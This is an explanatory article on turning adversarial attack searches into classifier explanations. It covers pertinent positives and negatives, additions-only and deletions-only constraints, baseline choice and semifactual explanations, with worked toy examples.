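# Using adversarial attack algorithms to explain a classifier: unconstrained, additions-only and deletions-only search

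## Adversarial attacks, explanations and the idea of reusing one for the other

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. For example, one might label a photograph "ostrich", a scanned digit "3" or an invoice "high risk". Most image classifiers are neural networks, and people can't read the reason for a particular label from the network's learned parameters. Researchers in two fields study classifiers by changing an input and recording how the output changes. Those in adversarial machine learning look for small changes that make the classifier mislabel the input, while those in explainable AI look for the features of the input that account for its label.

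The same kind of search can produce both attacks and explanations. *Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) adapts an attack algorithm to produce explanations, mostly by restricting the changes it can make. In one search, the algorithm may only add features to the input. In the other, it may only delete them, and what remains must keep the original class, whereas an attacker tries to change the class.

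### Scores, perturbations and attacks

A classifier receives an input as a list of numbers, called features. In a greyscale image, each feature is the brightness of one pixel, from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The network turns this list into one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function then exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives positive numbers that add up to 1 and that people read as probabilities. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Softmax preserves the order of the classes, so the class with the largest logit also has the largest probability, and the classifier gives that class as its answer. A change to the input changes the answer when it gives another class the largest logit.

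An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, usually imperceptibly, so that the model misclassifies it. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the earliest known attacks of this kind to 1988 and attacks on spam filters to 2004. In 2013 two groups independently worked out how to find such inputs by optimisation. They computed how the output responds to a small change in each feature, and moved the features accordingly. *EAD* (Chen, Sharma and colleagues, 2017), which describes the attack that the 2018 explanation method builds on, shows three near-copies of an ostrich photograph that a leading image classifier of the time labelled "safe", "shoe shop" and "vacuum". NIST describes a history of published defences that stronger attacks later broke. A search of this kind on an ordinary classifier is therefore likely to find adversarial examples close to the original input.

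The perturbation, written δ, is the difference between the altered input and the original. It has one entry per feature, which is zero if the attack didn't change that feature. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong class in advance, while in an untargeted attack, any wrong class counts as success. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) describe the untargeted attack as a quicker but often less accurate alternative to running a targeted attack for every other class and keeping the result closest to the original.

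### Measuring a change

"Small" needs a definition, and there are several. Take an image of four pixels with brightness (0, 0.5, 0.4, 0), and suppose an attack changes it to (0.3, 0.5, 0, 0). The perturbation is δ = (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0). A second attack on the same image spreads its change over all four pixels, with δ = (0.25, 0.25, −0.25, 0.25). Three common measures give these sizes:

| Measure | How to compute it | (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0) | (0.25, 0.25, −0.25, 0.25) |
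|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | count the entries that are not zero | 2 | 4 |
| L1 | add up the entries, ignoring signs | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| L2 | square the entries, add them, take the square root | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The two changes are equally large under L2. The first is smaller under L0 and L1 because it leaves half the image untouched. Attack papers also use L∞, the largest single entry, and the second change is smaller under that measure. Carlini and Wagner decline to name a best measure because none matches human perception perfectly.

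The number of changed features matters more for an explanation than for an attack. A reader can take in a change to two pixels or two symptoms, but a slight change to every feature may fool a classifier and still be useless as an explanation. The L0 norm counts the changed features directly, but it moves in whole steps and so gives an optimiser no useful gradient. Chen and colleagues use the L1 norm instead, because penalising the total absolute change tends to push many of the individual changes to exactly zero.

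All of these measures ignore the signs of the entries. If black means "nothing here", the first perturbation adds a missing pixel (0 becomes 0.3) and deletes an existing one (0.4 becomes 0), but its size would be the same if both entries were positive. A limit on size therefore allows both additions and deletions, and restricting the search to one or the other requires a separate constraint.

### What an explanation of one prediction is for

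An explanation of a single prediction answers the question of why the classifier made it. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) reviews the philosophy and psychology of explanation and concludes that people use explanations mainly to learn. When something unexpected happens, they want to know its causes so that they can predict and control what happens next.

*The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) uses the common example of a loan refusal. A bank's system turns down an applicant, who then learns that she would have got the loan with a salary €5,000 a year higher and one fewer outstanding loan. This is a counterfactual explanation, a nearby input that receives a different prediction and is offered as a reason for the original one. The applicant can act on it or use it to contest the decision, and an engineer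 at the bank could use it to debug the model. Freiesleben also describes the applicant getting the loan by claiming two more pets than she owns. This input does reveal something about the model, mainly that it has a weakness. The same optimisation problem can produce either input, and researchers dispute whether counterfactual explanations differ from adversarial examples in anything but name.

Why-questions also tend to carry a comparison. People ask why P happened rather than Q, Miller found, even when they leave Q unsaid; P is the fact, and Q, the thing that did not happen, is the foil. The foil makes the question easier to answer. Miller's own illustration is a toy classifier that tells four kinds of arthropod apart:

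| Type | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 8 | no | 8 | no | 0 |
| Beetle | 6 | no | 2 | yes | 2 |
| Bee | 6 | yes | 5 | yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | no | 5 | yes | 2 |

Suppose the classifier labels a specimen a fly. To explain why it is a fly rather than a beetle, it is enough to say that it has five eyes and a beetle has two, which is the only difference between them in the table. Explaining why it is a fly at all takes both five eyes and two wings, because bees also have five eyes and beetles also have two wings. The philosopher Peter Lipton, whom Miller follows here, holds that contrastive questions are generally easier to answer because the answer has to exclude only one alternative instead of all of them. Van Bouwel and Weber, also in Miller's survey, don't accept that a plain "why P?" always implies a foil. They treat it as a separate question,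 which people ask out of curiosity about how a fact fits into the world.

Researchers in formal explainable AI, who apply logic and proof to classifiers, have defined the distinction precisely. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) describes an abductive explanation as an answer to why the input got class c, and a contrastive explanation as an answer to why it did not get some other class. The definitions use completions, which are full inputs made by fixing some features and filling in the rest. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their observed values preserves the prediction under every allowed completion. A set is contrastive if changing its features while all the others stay fixed can alter the prediction. An abductive explanation (AXp) is a minimal sufficient set, meaning that it would no longer be sufficient if any feature were removed.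 A contrastive explanation (CXp) is likewise a minimal contrastive set.

Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, give an example small enough to check by hand. Their classifier has three features, each 0 or 1. It outputs 1 if the third feature is 1 or the first two are both 1, and 0 otherwise. The input (1, 0, 0) therefore gets class 0. If the second and third features stay at 0, the output is 0 whatever the value of the first, so those two features together form the AXp. Changing either of them to 1 and leaving the rest of the input alone changes the output to 1, so each is a CXp by itself. One altered input is enough to establish a contrastive set, but a claim that a set is sufficient must hold for every combination of values of the remaining features. There are only two combinations here, but with a few hundred pixels there are far too many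 to try.

### Pertinent positives and pertinent negatives

Doctors use both kinds of answer without the logic. Dhurandhar and colleagues take their vocabulary from medicine and criminology, and their main example is a diagnosis. If a patient has a cough, a cold and a fever but no sputum (phlegm) or chills, the doctor will most likely diagnose flu rather than pneumonia. The cough, cold and fever are the pertinent positives, the findings whose presence supports the diagnosis. Sputum and chills are the pertinent negatives, the absent findings that would shift the diagnosis to pneumonia if present.

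Clinicians routinely report absent findings. In *Ten Practical Tips for a Successful Presentation*, Matsuo, Okhuysen and Barnett (2025) advise infectious disease trainees to report key absent findings along with the positive ones, because the audience needs both to rank the possible diagnoses. The flu example is an illustration and would make a poor rule. The US CDC's guidance for health professionals, *Clinical Signs and Symptoms of Influenza*, lists both chills and a nonproductive cough (one that brings up no sputum) as typical of flu, so the missing sputum fits flu but the missing chills do not.

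Dhurandhar and colleagues define a pertinent positive as minimally sufficient for the classification, yet they also say that the cough, cold and fever in their example could point to flu or pneumonia. Both statements can hold if the three symptoms suffice for a diagnosis of flu only when all other symptoms are counted as absent. If the other symptoms are unknown, the patient might have either illness.

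Each of the classifier's input features has a baseline value that means the feature is absent, such as black in an image of a white digit. A pertinent positive is a smallest part of the input that still gets the original class when everything else is at the baseline. A pertinent negative is a smallest set of absent features whose addition would change the predicted class. In one of the 2018 examples, the classifier labels a handwritten digit a 3, and the pertinent negative is a short horizontal line at the top that would turn the 3 into a 5. The full explanation is that the image is a 3 because it contains the strokes in the pertinent positive and lacks that line.

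By this definition, a pertinent negative always has a foil, because the added features must move the input into another class. Dhurandhar and colleagues expect pertinent negatives to help most when two classes are similar, such as flu and pneumonia. They suggest that pertinent positives are probably enough to tell a microwave from an aeroplane. A picture of a microwave lacks so many features that would make it look like something else that listing them would overwhelm the reader.

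### How the explanation searches differ from an attack

Dhurandhar and colleagues name two differences between their method and the attacks it came from. The first is the direction in which features may change. They describe untargeted attacks as "largely unconstrained", in that they add and delete features at the same time. The search for a pertinent negative may only add features, and the search for a pertinent positive may only delete them. The perturbation (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0) from the four-pixel image would be a valid attack, but neither explanation search could return it. The restriction is sensible because, when an attack changes the class by brightening one pixel and darkening another, nobody can tell from the result alone whether the class depended on something present or something missing.

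The second difference is the goal, and it applies only to pertinent positives. The search for a pertinent negative still tries to change the class, as an attack does, but the search for a pertinent positive looks for features that are enough by themselves to keep it. Here δ is the part of the input that the search keeps. A small δ therefore means that nearly all of the input has been removed, whereas in an attack it means that the input has barely changed. The classifier has to judge what remains, such as a few strokes on a black background, which may be unlike anything in its training data.

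The word "unconstrained" has two meanings in research on adversarial attacks. In the sense of Dhurandhar and colleagues, an unconstrained attack can change the input in any direction but must keep the total change small. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) also uses the word for attackers who face no limit on the size of the change. It proposed a contest in which an attacker could submit any picture, without starting from an original image, provided that human judges agreed that it clearly showed a bird or clearly showed a bicycle and the model confidently gave the wrong answer.

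*Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018) formally defines the same broad notion. Any image counts if the classifier's label differs from the true one, so the familiar examples with small perturbations form a subset. The term is still used loosely, which Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) criticise in *SCOOTER*, where they propose a narrower definition. Unlike the broad one, it starts from a given image. It allows changes outside the usual size limits, such as a new colour for a background wall, as long as people would still give the image the same label and would hardly notice the edit. Neither definition distinguishes adding from deleting.

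### The order of the work

Anyone who turns an attack into an explanation has five things to settle, and a mistake early on spoils the later steps.

1. Choose the question: whether the search should change the class or keep it, and whether it should add features or delete them.
2. Decide what counts as absent. Black is a natural choice for a white digit on a black background, but a colour photograph or a blood pressure reading has no obvious equivalent.
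3. Run the search, with a penalty on size and a hard rule on direction.
4. Check the result. One run of the classifier confirms that an addition changes the class. A set of features that keeps the class against a blank background may lose it against some other background.
5. Judge whether the features amount to a reason that a person could use, or whether the search has merely hit on a quirk of the network, like the one that made a vacuum of an ostrich.

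## Choosing the question: change the class or keep it, add or delete

Combining a goal with a set of allowed edits gives four useful searches. A classifier small enough to work through by hand shows how much their answers can differ.

The classifier takes six features, a to f, each either present (1) or absent (0), and computes the score

3a + b + c − 3d − e − f − 0.5

A positive score means class A and a negative score means class B. The input to be explained has a, b and c present and d, e and f absent, so its score is 3 + 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 4.5 and its class is A. The size of a change is the number of features it alters. This equals the change's L1 norm when features are 0 or 1.

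| Search | Allowed edits | Goal | Smallest answer | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained class change | add and delete | reach B | delete a, add d | −1.5 |
| Additions-only class change | add | reach B | add d, e and f | −0.5 |
| Deletions-only class change | delete | reach B | delete a, b and c | −0.5 |
| Class-keeping search | delete | stay in A | keep only a, only b or only c | 2.5, 0.5 or 0.5 |

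### When to use each search

The unconstrained search finds the fewest edits, whether additions or deletions, that would change the classifier's answer. Deleting a and adding d each lower the score by 3. Either edit alone leaves it at 1.5, and any other pair of edits lowers it by at most 4, so deleting a and adding d is the only two-edit solution. This search suits an engineer who wants to know how close an input is to the boundary between classes. It also suits someone who wants a different decision and doesn't mind how she gets it, such as a loan applicant who could both earn more and pay off a debt.

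The additions-only search finds what is missing from the input that would have made it a B. Any two additions leave the score at 0.5 or higher, so the pertinent negative is d, e and f together. This is the right search when an absence is informative. Dhurandhar and colleagues trained a network to sort a corporation's invoices into low, medium and high risk. One medium-risk invoice came from a registered vendor in a high-risk country and was for a risky type of goods. The pertinent negative was the vendor's appearance on a list of forbidden parties, and an expert agreed that such a listing would get the invoice blocked. The search could have moved the invoice to either low or high risk, and high risk was closer. A manager who wanted to know why the invoice wasn't low risk would have to make low risk the target.

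Some papers use "pertinent negative" more loosely. Artelt and Hammer (2020), in *Efficient computation of contrastive explanations*, define it as the smallest change in any direction that leads to another class, which makes it a counterfactual explanation. Their definition drops the rule that a pertinent negative may contain only absent features, so on the six-feature classifier it gives "delete a, add d".

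A deletions-only search for a class change finds the features whose loss would overturn the decision. Here all three present features must be deleted, since any one of them alone keeps the score above zero. This search is useful when inputs can disappear, for example when a sensor fails or an applicant withdraws a document. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, call the image version a "deletion game", in which the goal is to find the smallest region whose removal makes the score for the target class drop sharply. They usually remove a region by blurring it.

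A one-directional search may have no solution. Adding every absent feature takes the score to −0.5, and so does deleting every present one. Suppose the search requires B to win by a confidence margin, κ, of at least 1. Then neither one-directional search can succeed, but the unconstrained search still succeeds with the same two edits.

The class-keeping search looks for a part of the input that is enough by itself to keep the class. With everything removed, the score is −0.5 and the class is B, so something has to stay. When the margin is 0, any one of a, b and c is an equally good pertinent positive, and an algorithm that returns one of them doesn't reveal the other two. When the margin is 2, only a is enough, because b and c reach just 1.5 even together. This search suits a reader who wants to see the positive evidence for a class reduced to a minimum.

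Its result is a fairly weak guarantee. Keeping a is enough to preserve the class as long as d stays absent, whereas a sufficient set would have to preserve it under every allowed completion. In *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations*, Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026) define an intermediate property, deletion sufficiency, which requires the class to stay the same under every deletion that leaves the explanation in place. They note that many practical tests check only the case where everything else is deleted. The search for a pertinent positive also checks only that case.

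It helps to classify the blank input before running a class-keeping search. If the constant in the score were +0.5 instead of −0.5, an input with no features present would already belong to A, and the smallest part that keeps class A would be empty. For this case, Artelt and Hammer suggest giving only the pertinent negative, or forcing some features to stay. Every classifier puts the blank input in some class, so at a margin of 0 the search returns an empty part for any input of that class. Weinbauer and colleagues prove that if no deletion can take an input out of its class, even an empty explanation is deletion sufficient. A graph without cycles is an example, since removing parts of it can never create a cycle.

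### What each search penalises

Both the attack and the class-keeping search minimise the size of δ, which is the change to the input in an attack and the kept part in the class-keeping search. Let x0 be the original input, let 0 be the baseline value of every feature, and let ‖δ‖₁ be the L1 norm of δ. The attack solves this problem:

- find the smallest ‖δ‖₁ such that x0 + δ gets a different class.

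The penalty holds the altered input close to x0. In the search for a pertinent positive, each entry of δ lies between 0 and the original value, and the problem becomes:

- find the smallest ‖δ‖₁ such that δ by itself gets the original class.

The penalty now measures distance from the blank input and pulls the result away from x0. To compare this with an attack, write the removed part as r = x0 − δ. Neither δ nor r has negative entries, so their sizes add up to the size of the input:

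‖δ‖₁ = ‖x0‖₁ − ‖r‖₁

The input is fixed, so ‖x0‖₁ is a constant, and making δ as small as possible is the same as making r as large as possible. In terms of what they remove, the two deletions-only searches are therefore:

- class change: find the smallest ‖r‖₁ such that x0 − r gets a different class;
- class-keeping: find the largest ‖r‖₁ such that x0 − r keeps the original class.

In the six-feature example, ‖x0‖₁ is 3. Keeping only a gives δ a size of 1 and r a size of 2, while changing the class requires an r of size 3. The search has to reverse both the goal and the penalty. If it kept the attack's penalty on distance and only swapped "change the class" for "keep the class", the best answer would be to delete nothing, since the untouched input already has the right class.

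Dhurandhar and colleagues also penalise the squared L2 norm of δ. That term shrinks too as the search removes more, though not in the same proportion, so it also favours removing more.

Fong and Vedaldi's formulas show the same reversal. Their mask m gives each pixel a number between 0 (remove) and 1 (keep), f is the score of the target class on the masked image, and λ weights the size penalty. The deletion game minimises λ‖1 − m‖₁ + f, which penalises every pixel removed and favours a low score. The preservation game minimises λ‖m‖₁ − f, which penalises every pixel kept and favours a high score. Fong and Vedaldi describe the two games as symmetric, which is true of the formulas, but the games need not find the same regions.

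The meaning of δ varies between papers. Artelt and Hammer write the pertinent positive as the original input minus δ, so their δ is the removed part, which is called r here. Like Dhurandhar and colleagues, they minimise the size of what is left.

The L1 penalty applies to the values of the kept features as well as to their number. Suppose the search could keep a feature at any strength between 0 and 1. Keeping a at just above 1/6 would be enough for class A, because 3 × 1/6 cancels the constant 0.5. Keeping b or c instead would take a value just above 1/2. The search would then pick a even at a margin of 0, but keep it at about a sixth of its strength in the input. Artelt and Hammer saw this shrinkage in their experiments and added a second step, which leaves the removed features off and moves the kept ones back towards their original values. *Contrastive Explanations for Explaining Model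 Adaptations* (Artelt, Hinder and colleagues, 2021) allows two definitions of a pertinent positive. The strict one holds every kept feature at its original value, while the relaxed one only requires it to be close. Under the relaxed definition, a reader needs to see the kept features' values as well as their names.

### Why one answer does not reveal the other

The features whose removal changes a classifier's decision are not always the same as the features that suffice for it. Two small classifiers show why. Each has two features, p and q, both present in the input.

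| Rule for class A | Smallest deletion that changes the class | Smallest part that keeps the class |
|---|---|---|
| both p and q must be present | p, or q | p and q together |
| either p or q must be present | p and q together | p, or q |

Under the "both" rule, deleting p changes the class, but p alone isn't enough for A. Under the "either" rule, p alone is enough for A, so we can delete p from an input that also has the other feature without changing the class. The six-feature input behaves like the "either" rule. Feature b alone keeps class A, but deleting b from the full input only lowers the score from 4.5 to 3.5.

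*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev et al., 2020) establishes an exact relation between the two kinds of set for formal explanations. Each AXp (minimal sufficient set) is a minimal hitting set of the CXps (minimal contrastive sets), and each CXp is a minimal hitting set of the AXps. A hitting set contains at least one member of every set on a list, and it is minimal if no member can be dropped.

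The same relation holds for deletions from the six-feature input, because removing a, b or c can only lower the score. The only minimal deletion that changes the class is {a, b, c}, so the minimal hitting sets are {a}, {b} and {c}, which are the pertinent positives at a margin of 0. Under the "both" rule, the minimal deletions are {p} and {q}, and the only set that hits both is {p, q}. Finding sufficient features this way requires the complete list of minimal deletions, but an attack typically returns only one.

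In photographs, the smallest region that is enough for a confident classification can be smaller or larger than the smallest region whose removal prevents one. In *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, Dabkowski and Gal (2017) give the example of a photograph of several seals. Parts of one seal's face, including the whiskers, are enough to make the classifier over 90% confident of "seal", but a much larger region must be removed to destroy the classification. *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports the opposite as the general pattern in its experiments, with fewer pixels needed to remove the evidence for a class than to maintain it. The two toy rules suggest a reason for the difference. Several seals are interchangeable evidence, like p and q under the "either" rule, whereas an object that the network recognises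 from several parts together is closer to the "both" rule.

Researchers sometimes claim more than their search tested. Fong and Vedaldi describe a Pekinese's face and the upper half of a truck as "minimally sufficient parts", but they found these regions with the deletion game, which tests the effect of removing a region and never shows the network that region alone. Dhurandhar and colleagues conversely claim that their pertinent positives are necessary as well as sufficient. *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness* (2025) proves that, under its formal definition, a feature is necessary for a prediction exactly when changing that feature alone can change the prediction. No single edit to the six-feature input brings the score below 1.5, so none of its features is necessary, although a, b and c are each a pertinent positive.

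Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, measured necessity and sufficiency in eight large language models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. The models matched 100 invented clients, each described by 18 features, with one of 13 financial advisors, and named the three features that had influenced them most. To score necessity, Pawar and colleagues changed one feature at a time and counted how often the recommendation changed. To score sufficiency, they kept one feature, marked the other 17 as unknown and counted how often the recommendation stayed the same. The correlation between the two scores' rankings of the named features, where 1 would mean identical rankings, ranged from 0.18 to 0.35 across the models. On a second task, rating the risk of prompts, it ranged from 0.38 to 0.87. The two properties overlap, but on the advisor task a feature's rank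 on one was a poor guide to its rank on the other. Both tests treat features one at a time, so they could miss combinations like p and q.

One response is to look for a set that passes both tests. *Beyond Sufficiency* (2026), which explains classifications of time series, defines the probability that a set preserves the prediction when kept and changes it when removed. Dabkowski and Gal train their system to find image regions that do well on both tests. Requiring both can make an explanation longer. In the six-feature example, the only set that passes both is {a, b, c}, which is every feature present in the input.

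### "Even if" explanations

The class-keeping search looks for the largest deletion that leaves the class unchanged. Its result has the form "Even if b and c had been missing, the answer would still have been A." Psychologists and philosophers call such a statement a semifactual. Unlike a counterfactual, it describes a change that would not alter the outcome. *Even if* (2022) gives the example of a rejected loan application that would still have failed even if the applicant had earned $500 more a month and had no second credit card. From this, the applicant can learn which efforts would be wasted. *The Utility of "Even if..." Semifactual Explanation to Optimise Positive Outcomes* (2023) argues that semifactuals can also help people who already have a good outcome, by showing how much better a deal they could have asked for.

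*Even-if Explanations* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2024) defines a semifactual as the largest change that keeps the prediction and a counterfactual as the smallest change that alters it. Its example is a hiring model that rejects an applicant only if she wants a part-time job and asks for at least $5,000 a month. An applicant who wants full-time work on site and asks for less than $5,000 would still be hired even if she worked remotely and either asked for $5,000 or more or worked part-time.

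By this definition, deleting b and c and adding e and f gives a four-edit semifactual for the six-feature input. The score falls to 0.5 and the class remains A. The class-keeping search can only delete features, so it stops at two edits and can't find this change. The four-edit change leaves only a and d untouched, the same two features that the smallest unconstrained attack alters.

That match is a coincidence of this example. The hiring applicant's nearest rejection changes her hours and her pay and leaves only the place of work unchanged. Her largest safe change covers the place of work and one of the other two features. Alfano and colleagues say they see no natural way to turn one problem into the other, although their results don't rule out such a way.

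Whether a pertinent positive counts as a semifactual depends on the definition, and researchers haven't agreed on one, as Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) report in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*. Some look for the largest change that keeps the outcome, and others for the smallest set of features that is enough for it. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) describes semifactuals as inputs that keep the prediction and stay as close as possible to the original, the reverse of Alfano and colleagues' definition. A pertinent positive fits the "largest change" definition if the search may only delete. It fits badly with Aryal and Keane's (2026) definition in *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI*. Their semifactual ideally changes one key feature as far as possible, keeps the others close to their original values and must be a plausible case, whereas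 a pertinent positive usually changes most of the input and needn't be plausible.

A semifactual also tells people what could have changed without altering the decision, while a pertinent positive tells them what kept the decision the same. Aryal and Keane tested whether people given the first also want the second. In their example, Mark has a credit score of 550 and gets a loan of $20,000. A plain semifactual tells him that he would have been accepted even if he had asked for $65,000, and a longer version adds that his fair credit score is the reason. They showed 15 people 32 loan scenarios and asked which version was more useful. Participants chose the longer version 69% of the time when the loan had been accepted and 80% of the time when it had been refused. The sample is small, and both versions were "even if" sentences, so the study doesn't show how people would judge a pertinent positive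 on its own.

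## Deciding what counts as absent and what may be added

In the six-feature classifier, an absent feature was a 0. Photographs and patient records have no built-in value for absence, and a classifier can't run on an input with gaps. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) explains that an image can't contain a "hole" for the network to ignore, so removing a pixel means giving it some other value. That value is called the baseline, and it has to be chosen before "add" and "delete" can be defined.

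### Black backgrounds and dark objects

Black is a good baseline for scanned digits, but it fails when the object is darker than its surroundings. For example, three neighbouring pixels from a photograph of a light tile with a dark crack might have brightness (0.9, 0.1, 0.9). Suppose a classifier reports a crack if the average of the two outer pixels exceeds the middle one by more than 0.5. Here the difference is 0.8, so it reports one. The table gives the explanations under two baselines, with the L1 and squared L2 penalties combined.

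| Baseline | Pertinent positive | Pertinent negative |
|---|---|---|
| black (0) | both outer pixels, at about 0.5 | brighten the middle pixel to about 0.4 |
| tile colour (0.9) | the middle pixel, at about 0.4 | darken both outer pixels to about 0.6 |

Both rows use the same image and classifier, but the baselines differ. With the black baseline, the evidence for a crack is the undamaged tile on either side, and the addition that would change the answer fills the crack in. With the tile's colour as the baseline, the evidence is the dark pixel itself, and the addition darkens its neighbours, since a wide dark patch isn't a crack.

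*Generating Contrastive Explanations with Monotonic Attribute Functions* (Luss, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes the same problem in colour photographs. Raising the pixel values of a dark object towards those of a lighter background makes the object vanish, but the search would record this as an addition. A black object on a black background is harder still, because its pixels have the same value as the empty space around it.

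Other explanation methods share this weakness. Integrated gradients scores each pixel by comparing the input with a baseline image. *BEE* (2024) notes that with a black baseline, the method may not highlight black pixels even when they make up the object of interest. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the examples of black pixels on a car and grey pixels on a house, which carry information even though black and grey are often used to represent its absence.

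For colour images, Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest using the most prominent pixel value, such as the median or the most common one. This would give the right baseline for the tile but the wrong one for a close-up in which the object fills most of the frame, because the object's own colour would count as absence. No single value fits a background of several colours. Blurring avoids choosing a colour, but a pixel that resembles its neighbours hardly changes when blurred, so it may seem unimportant.

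Attribution methods score every pixel by its importance to a prediction. A common way to grade these methods is to replace pixels with a baseline that stands for absence, highest-scored first, and see how fast the classifier's score falls. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) graded over 15 methods this way on more than 2,000 photographs and found that the ranking changed with the baseline. They also proved that which method ranks best can depend on the baseline even for a linear classifier.

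For example, suppose the score is 3p + q, with p = 0.2 and q = 0.9. Setting p to 0 lowers the score by 0.6 and setting q to 0 lowers it by 0.9, so q looks more important. If "removing" a feature instead means adding random noise to it, the same noise changes the score three times as much when added to p as when added to q, so p looks more important.

Picard and colleagues want a baseline that removes information without producing images very unlike those the network was trained on. None of the existing baselines they tested did both. For most of them, the network still classified an image made entirely of baseline with high confidence. This is a problem for pertinent positives too, because the blank part of the input may be evidence for a class. Picard and colleagues instead generate a baseline image for each network that brings the activations in the network's second-to-last layer to zero.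 This baseline achieved a better trade-off between the two aims than the others.

### Typical values in tables

Zero is often a poor baseline for a tabular feature because it may be an impossible value, such as a blood pressure of zero in a living patient. *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (2021) warns that a zero baseline can make the scores of tabular features meaningless, and it found no baseline that worked best in every case.

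Dhurandhar, Pedapati and colleagues (2019), in *Model Agnostic Contrastive Explanations for Structured Data*, extended the 2018 method to tables. They say the user should ideally set a baseline for each feature. Otherwise, they use the median for numbers and the most common value for categories. Outliers barely affect the median, and unlike the mean, it is 0 for a column that is mostly zeros. They choose the most common category because, they argue, rare values are more informative. For example, most people in a set of health records don't have cancer, so having it stands out.

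Categories have no natural order, so the method ranks them by frequency. If A occurs 11 times, B 6 times and C once, it places them at 0, 0.5 and 1. An additions-only search could change B to C but not B to A. But frequency is a crude substitute for absence. In a chest clinic where most patients have a cough, the method would treat a cough as the baseline and not having one as an addition.

One of their examples is a rejected loan application. According to the pertinent negative, the applicant would have got the loan with more money in her current account, a lower instalment rate and no dependants. The last two changes would ordinarily be called reductions, but they count as additions here because the method measures only distance from the typical value.

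Dhurandhar and colleagues tested the 2019 method on five datasets. Every pertinent positive kept the class and every pertinent negative changed it. A finance expert who reviewed 50 explanations of a decision tree found 41 of the pertinent positives and 39 of the pertinent negatives reasonable. But each dataset had only one set of baselines, so the results don't show whether the median was better than other choices.

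### Which changes count as additions

Let x0ᵢ be the original value of feature i, xᵢ its new value and bᵢ its baseline. The allowed regions are:

- additions only: |xᵢ − bᵢ| ≥ |x0ᵢ − bᵢ|
- deletions only: |xᵢ − bᵢ| ≤ |x0ᵢ − bᵢ|

A feature at its baseline is supposed to carry no signal, so its distance from the baseline measures how much signal it carries. Moving the feature away from the baseline adds signal, and moving it back removes signal. If the baseline is black, an addition can only brighten a pixel, but if the baseline is the colour of a light tile, an addition usually darkens it.

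For images with a black background and brightness from 0 to 1, the rules become limits on each δᵢ. It lies between 0 and 1 − x0ᵢ in the additions-only search and, as before, between 0 and x0ᵢ in the search for a pertinent positive.

The distance rule gives odd results when the baseline is in the middle of a feature's range. Suppose the baseline for body temperature is 37°C and the patient has a fever of 39°C. Lowering the temperature to 36°C counts as a deletion, because 36 is closer to 37 than 39 is. Lowering it to 34.5°C counts as an addition, even though the patient now has hypothermia instead of a fever. A stricter rule would also keep each value on its original side of the baseline.

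Alibi, Seldon's open-source Python library, implements these rules. The user supplies a no-information value (`no_info_val`), which is the baseline, and a minimum and maximum (`feature_range`). Each can be set once for all features or separately for each feature. Seldon's documentation page *CEM* advises using domain knowledge to choose the baseline and describes taking the median or mean of the training data as naive. For digits, it sets the baseline at −1, which is darker than any real pixel, so that brightening always counts as adding. Seldon's *Source code for alibi.explainers.cem* shows that after each step, the search resets any feature that has moved the wrong way to its original value. The default range runs from minus ten billion to ten billion, so a user who doesn't set one may get impossible values.

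Alibi's *Contrastive Explanations Method (CEM) applied to Iris dataset* explains a classifier that uses four measurements of a flower, each rescaled to have a mean of 0. The classifier gives one flower a 54% probability of being the species versicolor and a 45% probability of being virginica. The pertinent negative raises petal length from 0.71 to 1.03 and petal width from 0.92 to 1.05, which changes the classifier's label to virginica. The pertinent positive is zero for all four measurements, to within rounding error. The classifier already labels the average flower versicolor, so none of this flower's measurements need to be kept.

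The example also reveals a mismatch between two notions of absence in the software. The example sets the baseline at the median, but the empty pertinent positive is at 0, which is the mean. Seldon's code tests a pertinent positive by giving the classifier the difference between the original input and an altered copy, and a dropped feature is 0 in that difference whatever the baseline. On digits scaled from −0.5 to 0.5, a dropped pixel would therefore be mid-grey instead of black. The two notions agree only when the baseline is 0, so users can avoid the mismatch by shifting their data to make it 0 and adjusting the classifier to match.

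### From pixels to named attributes

Luss and colleagues define addition in terms of attributes that people can name, so they don't have to choose a colour to represent absence. An attribute function takes an image and returns a number that is higher when the attribute is more clearly present. An addition may raise these numbers but may not lower any of them, which is why the paper calls the functions monotonic. "Adding a smile" means producing a face that scores higher for smiling and no lower for glasses, a moustache or any other attribute.

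To draw the altered face, Luss and colleagues use a generative adversarial network, which turns a list of numbers into a realistic picture. They search over those numbers instead of over pixels. Penalties keep the new face close to the original and the number of added attributes small.

The main experiment by Luss and colleagues uses CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled with 40 attributes. The classifier sorts faces into eight classes, one for each combination of young or old, male or female, and smiling or not smiling. The explanations draw on 11 other attributes, such as high cheekbones, heavy makeup and grey hair. They left out the attributes that define the classes because citing a smile to explain why a face was classified as smiling would be uninformative. In a tutorial for AIX360, IBM's explanation toolkit, the classifier labels a man old and not smiling. The search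 produces a smiling version of him, with high cheekbones as the only listed addition.

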